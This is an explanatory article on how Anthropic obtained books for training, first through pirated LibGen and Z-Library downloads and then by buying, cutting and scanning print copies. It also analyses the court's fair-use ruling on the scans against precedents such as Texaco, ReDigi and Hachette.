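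Anthropic soon wanted more books, but the government was shutting down pirate libraries that kept their files in one place. In June 2021 Mann turned to BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another's computers instead of from a central server. He used it to copy at least five million books from LibGen. These were e-book files, generally with their covers, whereas Books3 contained only extracted text.

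The third collection, the Pirate Library Mirror, came from Z-Library, which other people had made by copying and improving LibGen. When Mann saw that the mirror was ready to download, he messaged colleagues "just in time!", and one answered "zlibrary my beloved". Engineers compared the mirror's seven million files with the five million they already had. In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded only the files it lacked, at least two million.

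The three downloads contain more than seven million copies but fewer distinct titles. The engineers' comparison probably detected identical files but not different files of the same book, because Anthropic still ended up with five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd* from LibGen and the mirror. Anthropic's own expert looked for 82 popular titles and found 65, 70 and 78 of them in the three collections, so at least 49 were in all three. Popular books are the most likely to appear more than once, so the rate of overlap across the whole library was probably lower, though neither side counted it systematically.

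Anthropic's founders may already have known LibGen. In *Motion to Compel Production of Anthropic Founder Records* (Geman and Nath, 2025), a letter to Alsup, the authors' lawyers alleged that Mann and Amodei had led OpenAI's downloading from LibGen in 2019 and 2020, when both worked there. They quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who had told The Atlantic, without naming anyone, that former employees created the datasets and that the company last used them in 2021. The lawyers wanted the two men's OpenAI records as evidence that both men knew what they were downloading, since a wilful infringer can owe higher damages. The letter is one side's argument, but Alsup found, without relying on it, that Mann knew Books3 and LibGen were pirated.

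### From free files to a shopping list

Anthropic trained several models on parts of these collections, then became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". Alsup quoted those words in his fair-use order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, without naming the speaker or giving a date. Anthropic kept the files anyway, and keeping them later cost it far more than the training did. According to Landymore, Anthropic denied using pirated books to train any commercial model. Alsup's findings don't directly contradict that, because he described training on portions of LibGen and the mirror without distinguishing research models from commercial ones.

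In his class order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup found that Anthropic's models suffered a "performance hit" after the company gave up the pirated books, and that it wanted to "recover" by finding books that were at least as good. This prompted the effort to identify books to buy. The simplest explanation of why a company with seven million free copies began buying print books is that it no longer wanted to train on the free ones. The quoted words come from workplace chat messages, and Alsup gave no figure for the loss, so it's hard to say how much worse the models became or whether anything else changed at the same time.

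Anthropic used LibGen as a catalogue when it first estimated the cost of buying books. Amodei and the company's head of training discussed the "cost to buy all the books in LibGen" and the probability that they could buy any given item. With a typical price, they could then estimate a budget. For example, if LibGen held five million different books, and 60% were for sale at $10 each (both invented figures), Anthropic would need $30 million to buy three million books.

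The buyers then filled a database with details of the books they wanted and hadn't yet bought. They aimed to buy each book only once. A second copy would have wasted money, and Anthropic had also found that a model trained on repeated texts memorised them and performed less well.

### A short attempt at licensing

When Turvey arrived in February 2024, Anthropic wanted him to get every book in the world with as little legal and business trouble as possible. Acquiring that many books normally means dealing with many rightsholders, and he tried the publishers first. According to Alsup's fair-use order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he sent "an email or two" to major publishers in spring 2024 about licensing books for AI training, then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had kept going, as another large technology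 company soon did with one major publisher.

Anthropic gave a very different account in its March 2025 motion. It said that it had "broadly explored" licensing through publishers and found this unworkable. Several publishers did not hold the necessary rights, and the few that could license their books offered small quantities on terms that Anthropic considered unjustifiable given how much text it needed. The three plaintiffs' publishers, Simon & Schuster, Hachette and Penguin Random House, had offered no licences.

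The two accounts overlap more than they first seem to. Anthropic can hardly have rejected publishers' terms without going beyond a first email, so "an email or two" probably understates what happened. But the three publishers said to have offered nothing may have refused, or Anthropic may have barely asked them. A man told to avoid a slog also had good reason to stop early, so his failure is weak evidence that nobody could have succeeded.

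Outsiders can't check the most important part of Anthropic's account because it rests on Turvey's declaration, in which the volumes and prices remain sealed. But Judge Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to seal a passage in the motion about the scale of the licensing effort. She wrote in her sealing order that those who had not licensed their works to Anthropic "already know who they are".

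Anthropic's more general argument was about transaction costs, the time and money spent on reaching a deal, apart from the price. The argument is convincing for individual authors, because Anthropic would have had to find and contact the owners of millions of books before it could start to bargain, and many of the deals would have been worth less than the work of making them.

Publishers could have shortened the process, though perhaps not as much as their large catalogues suggest. Graeber's 2007 contract for *The Good Nurse* gave his publisher the exclusive right to reproduce the book in print, audio and electronic formats, according to Alsup's class order in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Neither party probably had language models in mind. A cautious publisher might want to ask the author before selling training rights under such a contract, which would bring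 back the costs of dealing with individuals. This fits Anthropic's complaint that some publishers lacked the necessary rights.

However, Anthropic took the argument too far when it claimed that even a working market in book licences would give it no incentive to buy any, because books alone could not supply enough text and it could never license the rest of the web. That is hard to reconcile with its heavy spending on printed books, which could supply only a small share of the text it needed. It was evidently willing to pay for part of a training set. Anthropic also dismissed other AI companies' licensing deals because they covered a tiny fraction of those companies' data, but its own purchases also covered only a tiny fraction of its data.

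Anthropic could probably have licensed some books in 2024, but not millions of them in the time it had in mind. Alsup did not have to decide the question. He wrote that the evidence "could support either account", so on summary judgment he assumed that a licensing market could develop. He also read the evidence in the authors' favor when he remarked on the deals Turvey might have made. A jury could have found otherwise, and the authors lost their claim over training even with that assumption.

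### The sellers and the money

Anthropic could get large numbers of books from booksellers without discussing rights, which it could not do with publishers. Turvey and his team emailed major distributors and retailers, offering to buy their print copies in bulk for a "research library". Many of the books were second-hand. Their condition mattered less to Anthropic than to an ordinary reader because a contractor would cut off the bindings, but missing pages or heavy underlining would still spoil a scan.

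The titles of the court exhibits point to two sellers, one more firmly than the other:

- **Better World Books.** The exhibits in the sealing order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California include a list titled "BWB Remaining Currently Available Consumer Inventory". Newsroom Panama's *Anthropic's Secret Operation to Buy, Scan, and Destroy Books* names Better World Books as a supplier, which supports the obvious reading of the initials. The word "remaining" may mean that Anthropic had already bought or ruled out other stock.
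- **Oceano.** The authors filed an email to this firm, which the sealing order calls a Mexican bookseller. Anthropic was presumably looking for books in Spanish, but an email to a bookseller doesn't prove a purchase.

None of this proves who sold Anthropic the books. The case file contains a purchase agreement, but its title in the order doesn't name the seller. Lit Hub wrote that Anthropic also spent money at libraries, but Alsup mentioned only distributors and retailers, and Newsroom Panama described agreements with public libraries as something the company had considered. The Spinoff's *How AI is coming for second-hand books* cites an Anthropic spokesperson's statement to the Guardian that the company gets its books from mainstream commercial markets, which would cover almost any bookseller.

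The buyers wanted a variety of books. According to Martínez-Olguín, the minutes of a content acquisition meeting mentioned subjects and formats including consumer non-fiction, textbooks and religion. The interest in textbooks suggests that Anthropic wanted to do more than improve Claude's fiction writing.

Alsup's "many millions of dollars" covers buying the books, while Lit Hub, following the Washington Post, put the whole project at tens of millions. Martínez-Olguín also released an old figure for Anthropic's computing costs, partly because it showed "the scale of available budget not used to purchase books". Her point helps the authors, since a company with a large computing budget can't easily claim that it pirated books first because it lacked money. It is less relevant to licensing, where Anthropic's main complaint was the number of deals.

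### Why Anthropic kept quiet

In the 2024 planning document that set out Project Panama's aim, someone at Anthropic wrote, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Hershberger and Landymore both took the line from the Washington Post's report, and neither quoted a reason for the secrecy.

Landymore supplied one in his headline, which said that Anthropic knew the public would be disgusted. There is some support for this, since the same document made destroying books central to the project, and the anger that followed the disclosure would have been easy to predict. Lit Hub, also drawing on the Post's coverage, added that the programme had worried some people inside the company, who saw how literally it matched the complaint that AI firms rip off books.

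Commercial caution would explain the sentence just as well. If booksellers and rivals learn that a rich company wants every book in the world, the booksellers can raise prices and the rivals can start buying the same stock. Anthropic also had a legal reason to be discreet, because authors were already suing OpenAI and Anthropic would have invited a similar suit by announcing that it was copying millions of books without permission. In court the company defended its redactions on commercial grounds, but that doesn't prove what the writer of the planning document was worried about in 2024, because a judge would not have sealed anything to spare the company embarrassment.

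The phrase "research library" doesn't settle the matter either. A bookseller who read it would probably not have guessed that the buyer meant to throw the paper away, but it is also vague enough to keep a competitor from learning much. Anthropic most likely had both worries, and Landymore's headline presents a plausible motive as an established one.

The authors also filed an exhibit that the sealing order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists as "Email re PR Risk". The title shows that someone at Anthropic was thinking about public relations, but it doesn't identify the risk. In the accompanying brief, the authors attacked both the use of pirated files and the scanning, so the email may have been about piracy rather than the cutting machine.

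## How a bound book became training data

The court's findings cover most of the stages between buying a book and training on it, and ordinary scanning practice is a guide to much of the rest. Together they give a fair idea of what happened to, say, a second-hand paperback of 300 pages and 100,000 words, though no public document traces a single title through the whole process.

### Cutting and scanning

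Each book first had to be identified. Anthropic made its own catalogue of the books it was acquiring, according to Alsup's fair-use order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The quickest way to identify a modern book is by its ISBN, a number that publishers have used since 1970. In his class order for the same court, Alsup described Anthropic using ISBNs to learn about editions and languages. But the hardback and paperback of the same novel have different ISBNs, which is a drawback for a company that wants to buy each text only once. Books from before 1970 usually have no ISBN, so the buyers would have had to match those by title and author.

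Anthropic's contractors then cut the paperback apart. Landymore, quoting the court papers, mentioned a "hydraulic powered cutting machine" that would "neatly cut" the books. The wording sounds like a vendor's sales pitch, so it is better evidence of the method than of how neat the cuts were. Such a machine clamps a book flat and cuts through it a few millimetres from the spine, which removes the glue and leaves loose sheets. The contractors also trimmed the pages to a workable size, probably because sheets of equal size jam less often.

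Next, a worker loads the sheets into a feeder, and rollers pull them past sensors that photograph both sides at once. A 300-page book is 150 sheets, so one pass produces 300 images. The main risk is that two sheets stick together and go through as one, which leaves two pages out of the file. Old glue and folded corners make this more likely, and many of Anthropic's books were secondhand. *Determining the Best Method for Scanning Bound Materials*, a guide from the scanning firm The Crowley Company, recommends cutting and feeding for books in good condition.

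The scans were pictures of words, which a language model can't use as text. Optical character recognition (OCR) software identifies the letters in such pictures and converts them to text. The finished PDF held both the page images and the machine-readable text, so an engineer could look at a page or search its words. For paperbacks, it also included the front and back covers. Alsup didn't mention covers for hardbacks, presumably because their boards won't go through a feeder.

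The Center for History and New Media's *Becoming Digital*, an older guide for historians, advises scanning at 300 to 600 dots per inch for text recognition and considers black and white good enough. Before compression, a six-by-nine-inch page scanned at 300 dots per inch takes up about 0.6 megabytes in black and white and 14.6 in full colour, 24 times as much. A company that wanted only the words could scan in black and white, though colour would preserve the illustrations and can help the software read stained paper.

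Finally, according to Landymore, a recycling company was to collect the cut pages. After that, rescanning a missing page would require buying another copy, so a careful vendor checks the page count before handing over the paper.

### Scanning a book without cutting it

Libraries have scanned intact books for decades. The University of British Columbia's library photographs rare books, "ones we can't chop into pieces", with two cameras mounted over a cradle. Stanford University Libraries (2003) reported buying a robot that turned the pages by itself. *Internet Archive Book Digitization Workflow and Quality Assurance Process* (Miller, 2008) describes the procedure for the Scribe, the Internet Archive's non-destructive scanning station. Turvey must have known about such methods, since Google had to return the library books it borrowed for scanning.

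Scanners that don't require cutting are much slower than sheet-fed ones. The DAISY Consortium, which promotes accessible reading, puts heavy-duty models at 1,500 to 2,000 pages an hour, so a 300-page paperback takes 9 to 12 minutes. The Crowley Company's guide mentions a sheet-fed scanner that can reach 240 images a minute, which would finish the same book in 75 seconds.

Anthropic's scanning prices remain sealed, so this rough comparison assumes a wage of $20 an hour. The operator of an overhead scanner would cost 1 to 1.3 cents a page, or $3 to $4 for the paperback. With a sheet-fed machine averaging 200 images a minute, the operator would cost about 0.17 cents a page, or 50 cents a book, not counting cutting time. Across two million books, the difference in wages alone would be $5 million to $7 million.

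The full difference could be several times larger. *A Hybrid Systems Approach to Preservation of Printed Materials* put the labour of filming at 3 cents a page, but the whole cost at about 15 cents after adding equipment, overheads and profit. At the same ratio, leaving two million books intact would have cost an extra $25 million to $35 million. The ratio is a crude guide because it comes from microfilming, at a time when libraries were still choosing between microfilm and scanning. Still, even the lower estimate would have been noticeable in a project that cost tens of millions of dollars. *Non-Destructive and Destructive Book Scanning*, by Microform, which sells both services, also calls cutting faster and more cost-effective, and suggests it for duplicates and books that nobody needs to preserve.

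Cutting can also produce a better image. The pages of an open book curve towards the spine, and the DAISY Consortium warns that a camera may miss text there. Loose sheets lie flat, although a careless cut can remove words printed close to the binding. Conservators worry more about harming the original than about image quality. NEDCC, a conservation centre for books and documents, never uses sheet-fed scanners or automatic page-turners, to avoid wear and possible damage.

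Anthropic could have cut the books and kept the paper. The Crowley Company's *Choosing the Right Book Scanning Method* describes removing the binding and preserving the pages. But two million books, each two centimetres thick, would fill 40 kilometres of shelving. Throwing the paper away avoided the expense of storing it and later helped Anthropic's defence in court.

### How many scanners two million books would need

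The scanning proposal that Literary Hub quoted covered 500,000 to two million books over six months. To see what the upper figure implies, assume 300 pages per book and a scanner that averages 200 images a minute for eight hours a day on all 180 days. Only the number of books and the six months come from the proposal.

- 2,000,000 books × 300 pages = 600 million page images
- 600 million ÷ 180 days = about 3.3 million images a day
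- 200 images × 480 minutes = 96,000 images a day per scanner
- 3.3 million ÷ 96,000 = about 35 scanners

For 500,000 books, nine scanners would be enough. The table keeps the other assumptions and changes only the equipment.

| Method | Speed | Time for a 300-page book | Machines for two million books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning pages by hand on an ordinary scanner (Center for History and New Media) | 2–3 pages a minute | 100–150 minutes | About 2,300–3,500 |
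| Heavy-duty scanner for intact books (DAISY Consortium) | 1,500–2,000 pages an hour | 9–12 minutes | About 210–280 |
| Inexpensive sheet-fed scanner (DAISY Consortium) | 40–60 pages a minute | 5–7.5 minutes | About 115–175 |
| Production sheet-fed scanner at full speed (The Crowley Company) | 240 images a minute | 75 seconds | About 29 |

Thirty-five scanners is an optimistic estimate. If staff work only on weekdays, six months has about 130 working days and the total rises to roughly 48. If jams, reloading and checks also halve the average speed, it rises to about 96. But running the machines around the clock would cut the original 35 to 12. Alsup wrote of "service providers" in the plural, so several firms may have shared the work.

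The scanning industry could reach any of these totals with existing technology. Handling the books may have been harder than scanning them. Two million books in 180 days is about 11,100 a day, or 23 a minute over an eight-hour shift, and workers have to unpack, identify and cut each one. If the average book weighs 300 grams, more than three tonnes of paper go to recycling every day.

### What the software misreads

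OCR identifies letters largely by their shapes, so it confuses characters that look alike. An "r" followed by an "n" can become an "m", which turns "modern" into "modem". A capital "I", a lowercase "l" and the digit "1" are easy to mix up, and in books from before about 1800 the old long "s" often comes out as an "f". Page layout causes other errors. The software may read straight across two columns, drop a footnote into the middle of a sentence, or leave a hyphen in a word that the printer split between lines.

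A small error rate still produces many mistakes. If the paperback has 2,000 characters on a page, software that gets 99% of them right makes 20 errors a page and 6,000 in the book. At 99.9%, it makes two a page and 600 in the book. The software usually reads clean modern print well, but faded ink, underlining and unusual typefaces cause more errors.

These errors matter because a language model learns to predict whatever text it gets. "Tbe" instead of "the" breaks into unusual tokens, which wastes a little training on a sequence no writer intended. Scattered errors probably do little harm, because the model sees the correct spelling far more often. A mistake that recurs in thousands of books is worse, because the model may learn it as a regular feature of the language. Mistakes that form real words are also harder to filter out, because a spelling check won't flag "modem novel" as a misreading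 of "modern novel".

The software is especially likely to make mistakes with mathematics. If it misses that the 6 in 10⁶ (one million) is raised, the number becomes 106. Anthropic's staff thought mathematics and science books improved a model's coding, so some of the books they most wanted were among the hardest to convert accurately.

The scans were at a disadvantage to many of the pirated files, because an e-book made from a publisher's own file contains the original characters and needs no OCR. Some of the pirated books were scans too. To match what its staff called "old-books quality", Anthropic needed clean text as well as good titles. It kept the page images, so it could improve the text by running better OCR software on them years after the paper was gone.

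### Inside the central library

The PDFs joined the pirated files in what Anthropic called its "research library" or "generalized data area". Anthropic kept each file in its original form and made further copies as needed. Engineers could view individual books, and the company built search tools and worked on improving the catalogue. According to Alsup's fair-use order, "hundreds of engineers" could take copies from the library for other uses, and some made copies that were not for training. Anthropic disclosed so little about those copies that Alsup declined to say whether they were lawful.

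Anthropic needed a way to recognise duplicates, particularly because it had pirated many of the books it later bought. One method it used was hashing, which runs a file or a piece of text through a formula to produce a short code. Identical inputs give identical codes, so a computer can check millions of books for duplicates by comparing their codes. Alsup's class order explains that a difference in file type or formatting can change the code. Hashing whole files would therefore not match a scanned PDF with a pirated e-book of the same novel.

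A better comparison extracts the text, splits it into passages and hashes each one. If OCR errors spoil a fifth of the passages in a scan, the other four-fifths still match the e-book, which is more than enough to show that the two files contain the same work. Martínez-Olguín's sealing order released a snippet of chat that begins with "Min" and ends with "dedupe". This may refer to MinHash, a standard technique for finding nearly identical texts, but the order doesn't show the full word.

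Anthropic had other uses for this matching. Outside parties sometimes asked it to remove whole collections of books. It also wanted to stop Claude from reciting copyrighted text, which meant comparing Claude's output with known works.

A book in Anthropic's library was not necessarily used to train a model. Engineers chose which books to copy into a data mix, the selection of texts for training a particular model, by considering their language, their subject and even whether their authors were famous. They then revised their choices as they saw how the models performed. Alsup gave the example of two models, each trained on only a fraction of the scans, and cited in a footnote the authors' expert Zhao, who had identified at least three selections from the scanned books. That count doesn't show how many books were in each selection, so the odds that Anthropic trained on any particular paperback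 remain unknown.

Anthropic kept the books it didn't choose, which made sense because a later model might use them and storage costs little compared with buying and scanning a book again. Developers also need text that is deliberately left out of training, called held-out data, to test a model fairly. One court exhibit is titled "Held-Out Data Sources Memo", but the title doesn't show whether that data included scanned books.

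### The four kinds of copy

If engineers chose the paperback, they first made a working copy for the training set. They could then change or delete the copy without affecting the library's version.

From this they produced a cleaned copy, without page numbers and other repetitive or low-value text. A novel, for example, may print its title at the top of every other page. If those headings stayed in, the model would learn that a book's title can interrupt a sentence. Engineers could also remove duplicates and unwanted categories of books at this stage, when they could see the whole training set.

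The third version was a tokenised copy, in which Anthropic replaced the text with numbers from a dictionary it had made. The paperback becomes a list of about 130,000 numbers. Alsup wrote that this step reduced some words to simpler forms, such as "studying" to "study". Search engines often do that, but it would be an odd choice for a model that has to write grammatical English, because its training data would lack the word endings. Language models normally split a long word into pieces and keep all of them, so Alsup may have mixed up the two methods.

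Kaplan (2024) described the usual next step in *Declaration of Jared Kaplan in Support of Defendant's Opposition*, his evidence in a separate case in which music publishers had sued Anthropic over song lyrics. Engineers group the tokens into sequences and shuffle these into random batches, so that the model doesn't learn false connections from the order in which the texts were stored. The length of a sequence is redacted. If it were 8,000 tokens (an invented figure), the paperback would become 16 full sequences and a short remainder, scattered among pieces of websites, code and other books. The model would never process the whole novel in order, and could learn little about the connection between a clue in chapter one and its resolution in the final chapter. A model can learn such long-range connections from books only if the sequences are long enough to contain them.

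Kaplan also said that Anthropic gave no category of work extra weight in training, and that similar texts were interchangeable. This seems to conflict with Alsup's finding that Anthropic came to value well-written books most highly. Both could be accurate if the training software treated every token alike while engineers decided how many tokens should come from books. Kaplan was arguing that no particular song mattered much, which gave him a reason to emphasise that any one text was replaceable.

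The last kind of copy, the "compressed" text that the authors said a trained model retains, is the disputed one. Alsup assumed they were right, and even that a model could recite its training texts almost word for word. Kaplan said that a model stores statistical information in its parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and that the aim is to learn general patterns, not to memorise texts. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because a model can reproduce a passage if its parameters make each successive word likely enough.

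However, a model probably can't keep all the text it is trained on. Claude's size is not public, but a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would fill 140 gigabytes. Ten trillion tokens of training text, at about four bytes each, would fill 40 terabytes, nearly 300 times as much. Even compressed to an eighth of its size, the text would fill 5 terabytes. Such a model can hold only a small part of its training text word for word, and repetition strongly affects which part. It is much more likely to memorize a famous opening line that appears on thousands of web pages than a page from the middle of an obscure paperback that appears in the training text only once.

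## Whether a buyer may replace a printed book with a scan

The first-sale doctrine allowed Anthropic to cut up and discard the books it bought, but did not give it the right to copy them. The doctrine, in Section 109(a) of the Copyright Act, limits only the copyright owner's right to distribute copies, and a scan is a reproduction even if the buyer then destroys the book.

Anthropic had to defend the scanning as fair use. Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called it a "format change" in his order. The authors who sued accepted that Anthropic had paid for these printed library copies, and objected only that it had digitized them without permission.

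Nobody disputed that one digital file had replaced each discarded original, and there was no evidence that Anthropic had given the files to anyone outside the company. Alsup's ruling depends on these facts together, so a buyer whose situation differs on any of them can't assume the same result.

### The four factors

Alsup found the format change transformative under the first factor, the purpose and character of the use, even though a scan contains the same words as the book. He reasoned that easier storage and searching have nothing to do with the author's creative work. Bulk is a property of the paper, and a search reveals information about the text. A buyer who saves space or makes a book searchable takes nothing that copyright gives the author.

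He then considered the scanning under each exclusive right. He thought the reproduction unusual because one copy had entirely replaced another. The right to prepare derivative works covers adaptations that add or remove creative material, but a scan leaves the content unchanged, and the authors had conceded that they weren't suing over that right. On distribution, he noted that the files stayed in Anthropic's library.

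Judge Alsup ruled that replacing the printed books with scans was fair use, even though Anthropic had a commercial motive and even though, he assumed, authors could have charged more for digital copies than for print. On the pricing point, he cited *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons*, a 2013 Supreme Court decision, which said that copyright doesn't include a right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. This is one of the weaker steps in his reasoning, because *Kirtsaeng* was about a student who resold imported textbooks without copying them. A publisher's inability to control resale doesn't show that a buyer may make his own digital copy of a book when the publisher sells the digital edition separately.

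The second factor, the nature of the work, counted against Anthropic because the books were expressive, but Alsup wrote that it only slightly disfavoured fair use for the scans.

Copying a whole book often counts against the copier under the third fair use factor, but a judge must consider whether the amount was reasonable for the purpose. Someone who wants to replace a book needs to copy all of it. Alsup therefore found that this factor favored Anthropic, adding that there was no surplus copying because the company had destroyed the source copy.

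Alsup called the fourth factor, the effect on the market, neutral. He assumed that the authors had lost sales, because Anthropic would have bought new digital copies from them if it couldn't have bought used print ones, but he didn't think copyright entitled them to those sales. The authors also argued that digital files are easier to leak than paper. Alsup replied that discovery had produced no sign that Anthropic meant to share its library or couldn't protect it from outsiders, and that authors could sue over any copies that leaked. But when he discussed the pirated books, he noted that the library had no internal controls on access and use.

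The first factor strongly favoured Anthropic, the second was slightly against it, the third favoured it and the fourth was neutral. That was enough for Alsup to approve the scanning without a trial.

### Why training did not justify the scanning

Anthropic argued that it had copied the books only to train language models, and that scanning them was a reasonably necessary step towards that. Alsup disagreed, because the library had many possible purposes besides training. He approved the scanning "for reasons narrower than Anthropic offers", namely that the files saved space and were searchable.

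Anthropic's argument would have helped to excuse the pirated files too, since the company had also trained on some of those. Alsup's reason covers all the books the company had paid for, including any it never chose for training, but no others. Because his reason does not depend on training, a higher court could reject his separate ruling on training without making the scans unlawful. Anthropic could then keep its digital library but would need permission to train on it.

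Anthropic did not buy the books to save space. Alsup could set this aside because the Supreme Court had held in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) that a judge should examine what a copier did with a work, not what the copier intended. But another judge could describe the same conduct as gathering training text, and would then have to decide whether the training was fair before approving the scans.

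### Texaco, Sony and Napster

Alsup compared the format change with earlier cases in which people copied something they already had or were entitled to watch. The table lists those cases and two he didn't cite, *ReDigi* and *Hachette*.

| Case | What happened to the original | Who got the copy | Result for the copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sony* (1984) | The viewer had a broadcast, not a copy | The viewer, at home | Fair |
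| *Texaco* (1992; appeal 1994) | Stayed in circulation at the company | Scientists at the company | Not fair |
| *Napster* (2001) | Stayed with the person sharing it | Other users, in the millions of copies | Not fair |
| *ReDigi* (2018) | Deleted during the transfer, though a seller could keep duplicates | The buyer of a second-hand file | Not fair |
| *Hachette* (2024) | Stayed in storage or in a partner library | Members of the public | Not fair |
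| Anthropic's scans (2025) | Destroyed | Anthropic | Fair |

The idea that saving space can make a copy transformative comes from a remark about microfilm. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc.* (1992), Judge Pierre Leval of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled on photocopying at the oil company Texaco. Hundreds of its scientists shared three subscriptions to the journal *Catalysis*. One of them, Donald Chickering, kept photocopies of articles in his files. He said he needed copies he could write on and take into the laboratory, where chemicals might damage the original. A copy of eight or ten pages was also easier to carry home than a 200-page issue.

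Leval thought this argument had some merit. He wrote that copying a text onto plastic paper for use in a wet place, or onto microfilm to save space, "might be a persuasive transformative use". He would also have been more sympathetic if Chickering had been the journal's only subscriber and reader. But he ruled against Texaco because the main purpose of the photocopying was to give many scientists their own copies.

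The microfilm remark gives Anthropic modest support, because Leval was discussing a hypothetical case. His reason for ruling against Texaco is more helpful. Texaco had multiplied its copies, while Anthropic ended up with the same number of library copies as it had bought. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, made a similar point when it upheld the ruling in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc.* (1994). It was concerned with systematic copying by an institution that might otherwise have paid for licences or more subscriptions, and it left open whether a scientist working independently could make such copies for his own research.

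*Texaco* also shows that keeping copies inside a company is not enough to make them fair. Alsup's description of one copy replacing another fits the scan that took a paperback's place in the library, but Anthropic's engineers then made more copies from that scan. He approved the training copies for a separate reason and did not rule on copies for other purposes. If a hundred engineers had each saved a scanned textbook to read later, those copies would have closely resembled Chickering's photocopies.

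In *Sony Corp. of Am. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.*, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, Universal and Disney sued the maker of Betamax video recorders because viewers used them to tape television programmes. The Supreme Court held that recording a programme to watch it later at home was fair use. Alsup emphasised the Court's expectation that most viewers wouldn't distribute their tapes. Anthropic didn't distribute its scans either, and it had paid for its books, whereas the viewers were watching free broadcasts.

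But the Supreme Court also relied on the fact that the viewers had no commercial purpose. In *Texaco*, Leval quoted the Court's statement that copying for profit would be presumptively unfair, but added that courts readily overlook a profit motive when a use is transformative. *Sony* therefore helps a company like Anthropic only if a judge agrees that the format change was transformative, or at least that it did not harm the authors' legitimate market.

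In *A&M Records v. Napster*, the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Alsup, rejected an argument that users of Napster's file-sharing service were "space-shifting", or moving music they owned to a more convenient place. It did so because the service let them share copies with outsiders. Alsup used the case to limit his own ruling, so a buyer can't defend a more convenient copy on these grounds if the same process gives copies to strangers.

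He also cited *Lewis Galoob Toys v. Nintendo* (1992), another Ninth Circuit case, about a device that changed how a purchased video game played. The court found the use fair, partly because nobody had made surplus copies of the game. The comparison is looser because Anthropic made a complete new copy of each book and then discarded the original.

### ReDigi and the Internet Archive

ReDigi, a company that tried to create a second-hand market for songs bought on iTunes, lost in court even though its software deleted the seller's original file. *Capitol Records, LLC v. ReDigi Inc.* (2018), an opinion from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes how the software moved a song. It split the file into blocks of about 4,000 bytes. One block at a time, it copied the block into temporary memory, deleted it from the seller's permanent storage and sent the copy to ReDigi's server.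 ReDigi compared the process to a train leaving one station and arriving at another, because the complete song never existed in two places at once.

Leval, by then an appeals judge, wrote the opinion rejecting this argument. Storing the song on ReDigi's server made a new copy, and deleting the old one didn't change that. The court could not ignore the reproduction right just because a copier had tried to offset the new copy through "counterbalancing destruction". ReDigi's safeguards were also imperfect, since a seller could keep a duplicate on a memory stick.

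By the same logic, pulping a paperback doesn't turn its scan into the copy the buyer purchased, so the first-sale doctrine can't protect the scan. If Alsup meant that a one-for-one replacement falls outside the reproduction right, *ReDigi* contradicts him. But he didn't need to hold that, because he found the copying was fair use, and Leval had recognised that fair use could excuse a copy that the first-sale doctrine did not protect.

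ReDigi lost on fair use mainly because it sold songs in competition with the record companies, whereas Anthropic didn't sell its scans. Leval also observed that ReDigi wasn't delivering content in a more convenient form to someone already entitled to it. It is reasonable to say that Anthropic did this for itself. In a footnote, he set aside innocuous copies that computers unavoidably make, provided they don't compete with the rights holder. A deliberate scan of a whole book doesn't fit that description, but his concern with competition still favours Anthropic. On balance, *ReDigi* defeats a defence based on first sale but barely weakens one based on fair use.

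The Internet Archive's case is a more serious difficulty. The Archive, a nonprofit digital library, scanned printed books and lent the scans online. It normally lent no more copies of a title at once than it had in storage, and later also counted copies held by partner libraries. Its main source of books to scan was Better World Books, which probably also supplied Anthropic. The Archive had more than 3.2 million copyrighted books on its website, and users borrowed about 70,000 a day. Four publishers sued over 127 titles, all of which they also sold as e-books.

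The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for the publishers in *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024). The court accepted that the Internet Archive's lending of scanned books was noncommercial, but found that the scans served the same purpose as the originals and competed with them. The Archive had advertised the service to libraries with the phrase "You Don't Have to Buy it Again!"

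The obvious difference is that the Archive gave complete books to millions of people, while Anthropic didn't distribute its scans. The court described the question before it as whether an organisation could scan books and distribute the copies, so it didn't decide whether a buyer could scan a book for private use.

However, parts of its reasoning are hard to reconcile with Alsup's:

- **Transformation.** The Second Circuit wrote that digitising a printed work isn't transformative because it changes only the object that carries the text. It took this from the *Texaco* appeal, which Alsup had cited for the idea that making a copy less bulky might favour the copier. According to his own quotation, though, that was so only "if these purposes were dominant", and saving space was hardly Anthropic's dominant purpose.
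- **Derivative works.** The Second Circuit regards turning a novel into an e-book as a classic example of a derivative work. Alsup thought that a change of format without new content didn't qualify. The authors' concession meant that he didn't have to resolve the point.
- **Lost sales.** The Second Circuit counted harm to the market for a book in any format, including e-books. Alsup assumed that the authors had lost digital sales but treated the loss as one that copyright doesn't protect against.

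The disagreement over lost sales would probably matter most in another case, because judges consider what would happen if everyone did the same thing. Suppose 1,000 companies each want a digital copy of a reference book, and each buys a used paperback and scans it instead of buying the e-book. Even if no company shares its scan with anyone outside, the publisher loses up to 1,000 e-book sales. This is allowed under Alsup's reasoning, but a judge following *Hachette* might count the lost sales as serious harm.

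Alsup cited neither *ReDigi* nor *Hachette*. Second Circuit decisions don't bind a court in California, and he may have thought these two irrelevant because they involved distributing copies. But *Hachette* was only nine months old and dealt directly with scanning printed books, so his ruling would be more persuasive to judges elsewhere if he had explained why it didn't apply. Anthropic would have had a reasonable case in New York, since it kept its scans private, but it would have had a harder time winning the first factor and could easily have lost the fourth.

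### Whether Anthropic had to destroy the paper

Alsup found that what Anthropic had already done in Project Panama was lawful. He didn't say that copyright law forced the company to destroy the books, though this is a common claim. His finding doesn't mean that he would have found every alternative unlawful, and he didn't record any legal advice behind the decision to discard the paper.

Alsup's reasoning depended on Anthropic getting rid of the printed original, which kept the number of copies from rising. Cutting off the bindings had no legal significance of its own, so the same reasoning would apply to a book that a contractor scanned intact and then recycled.

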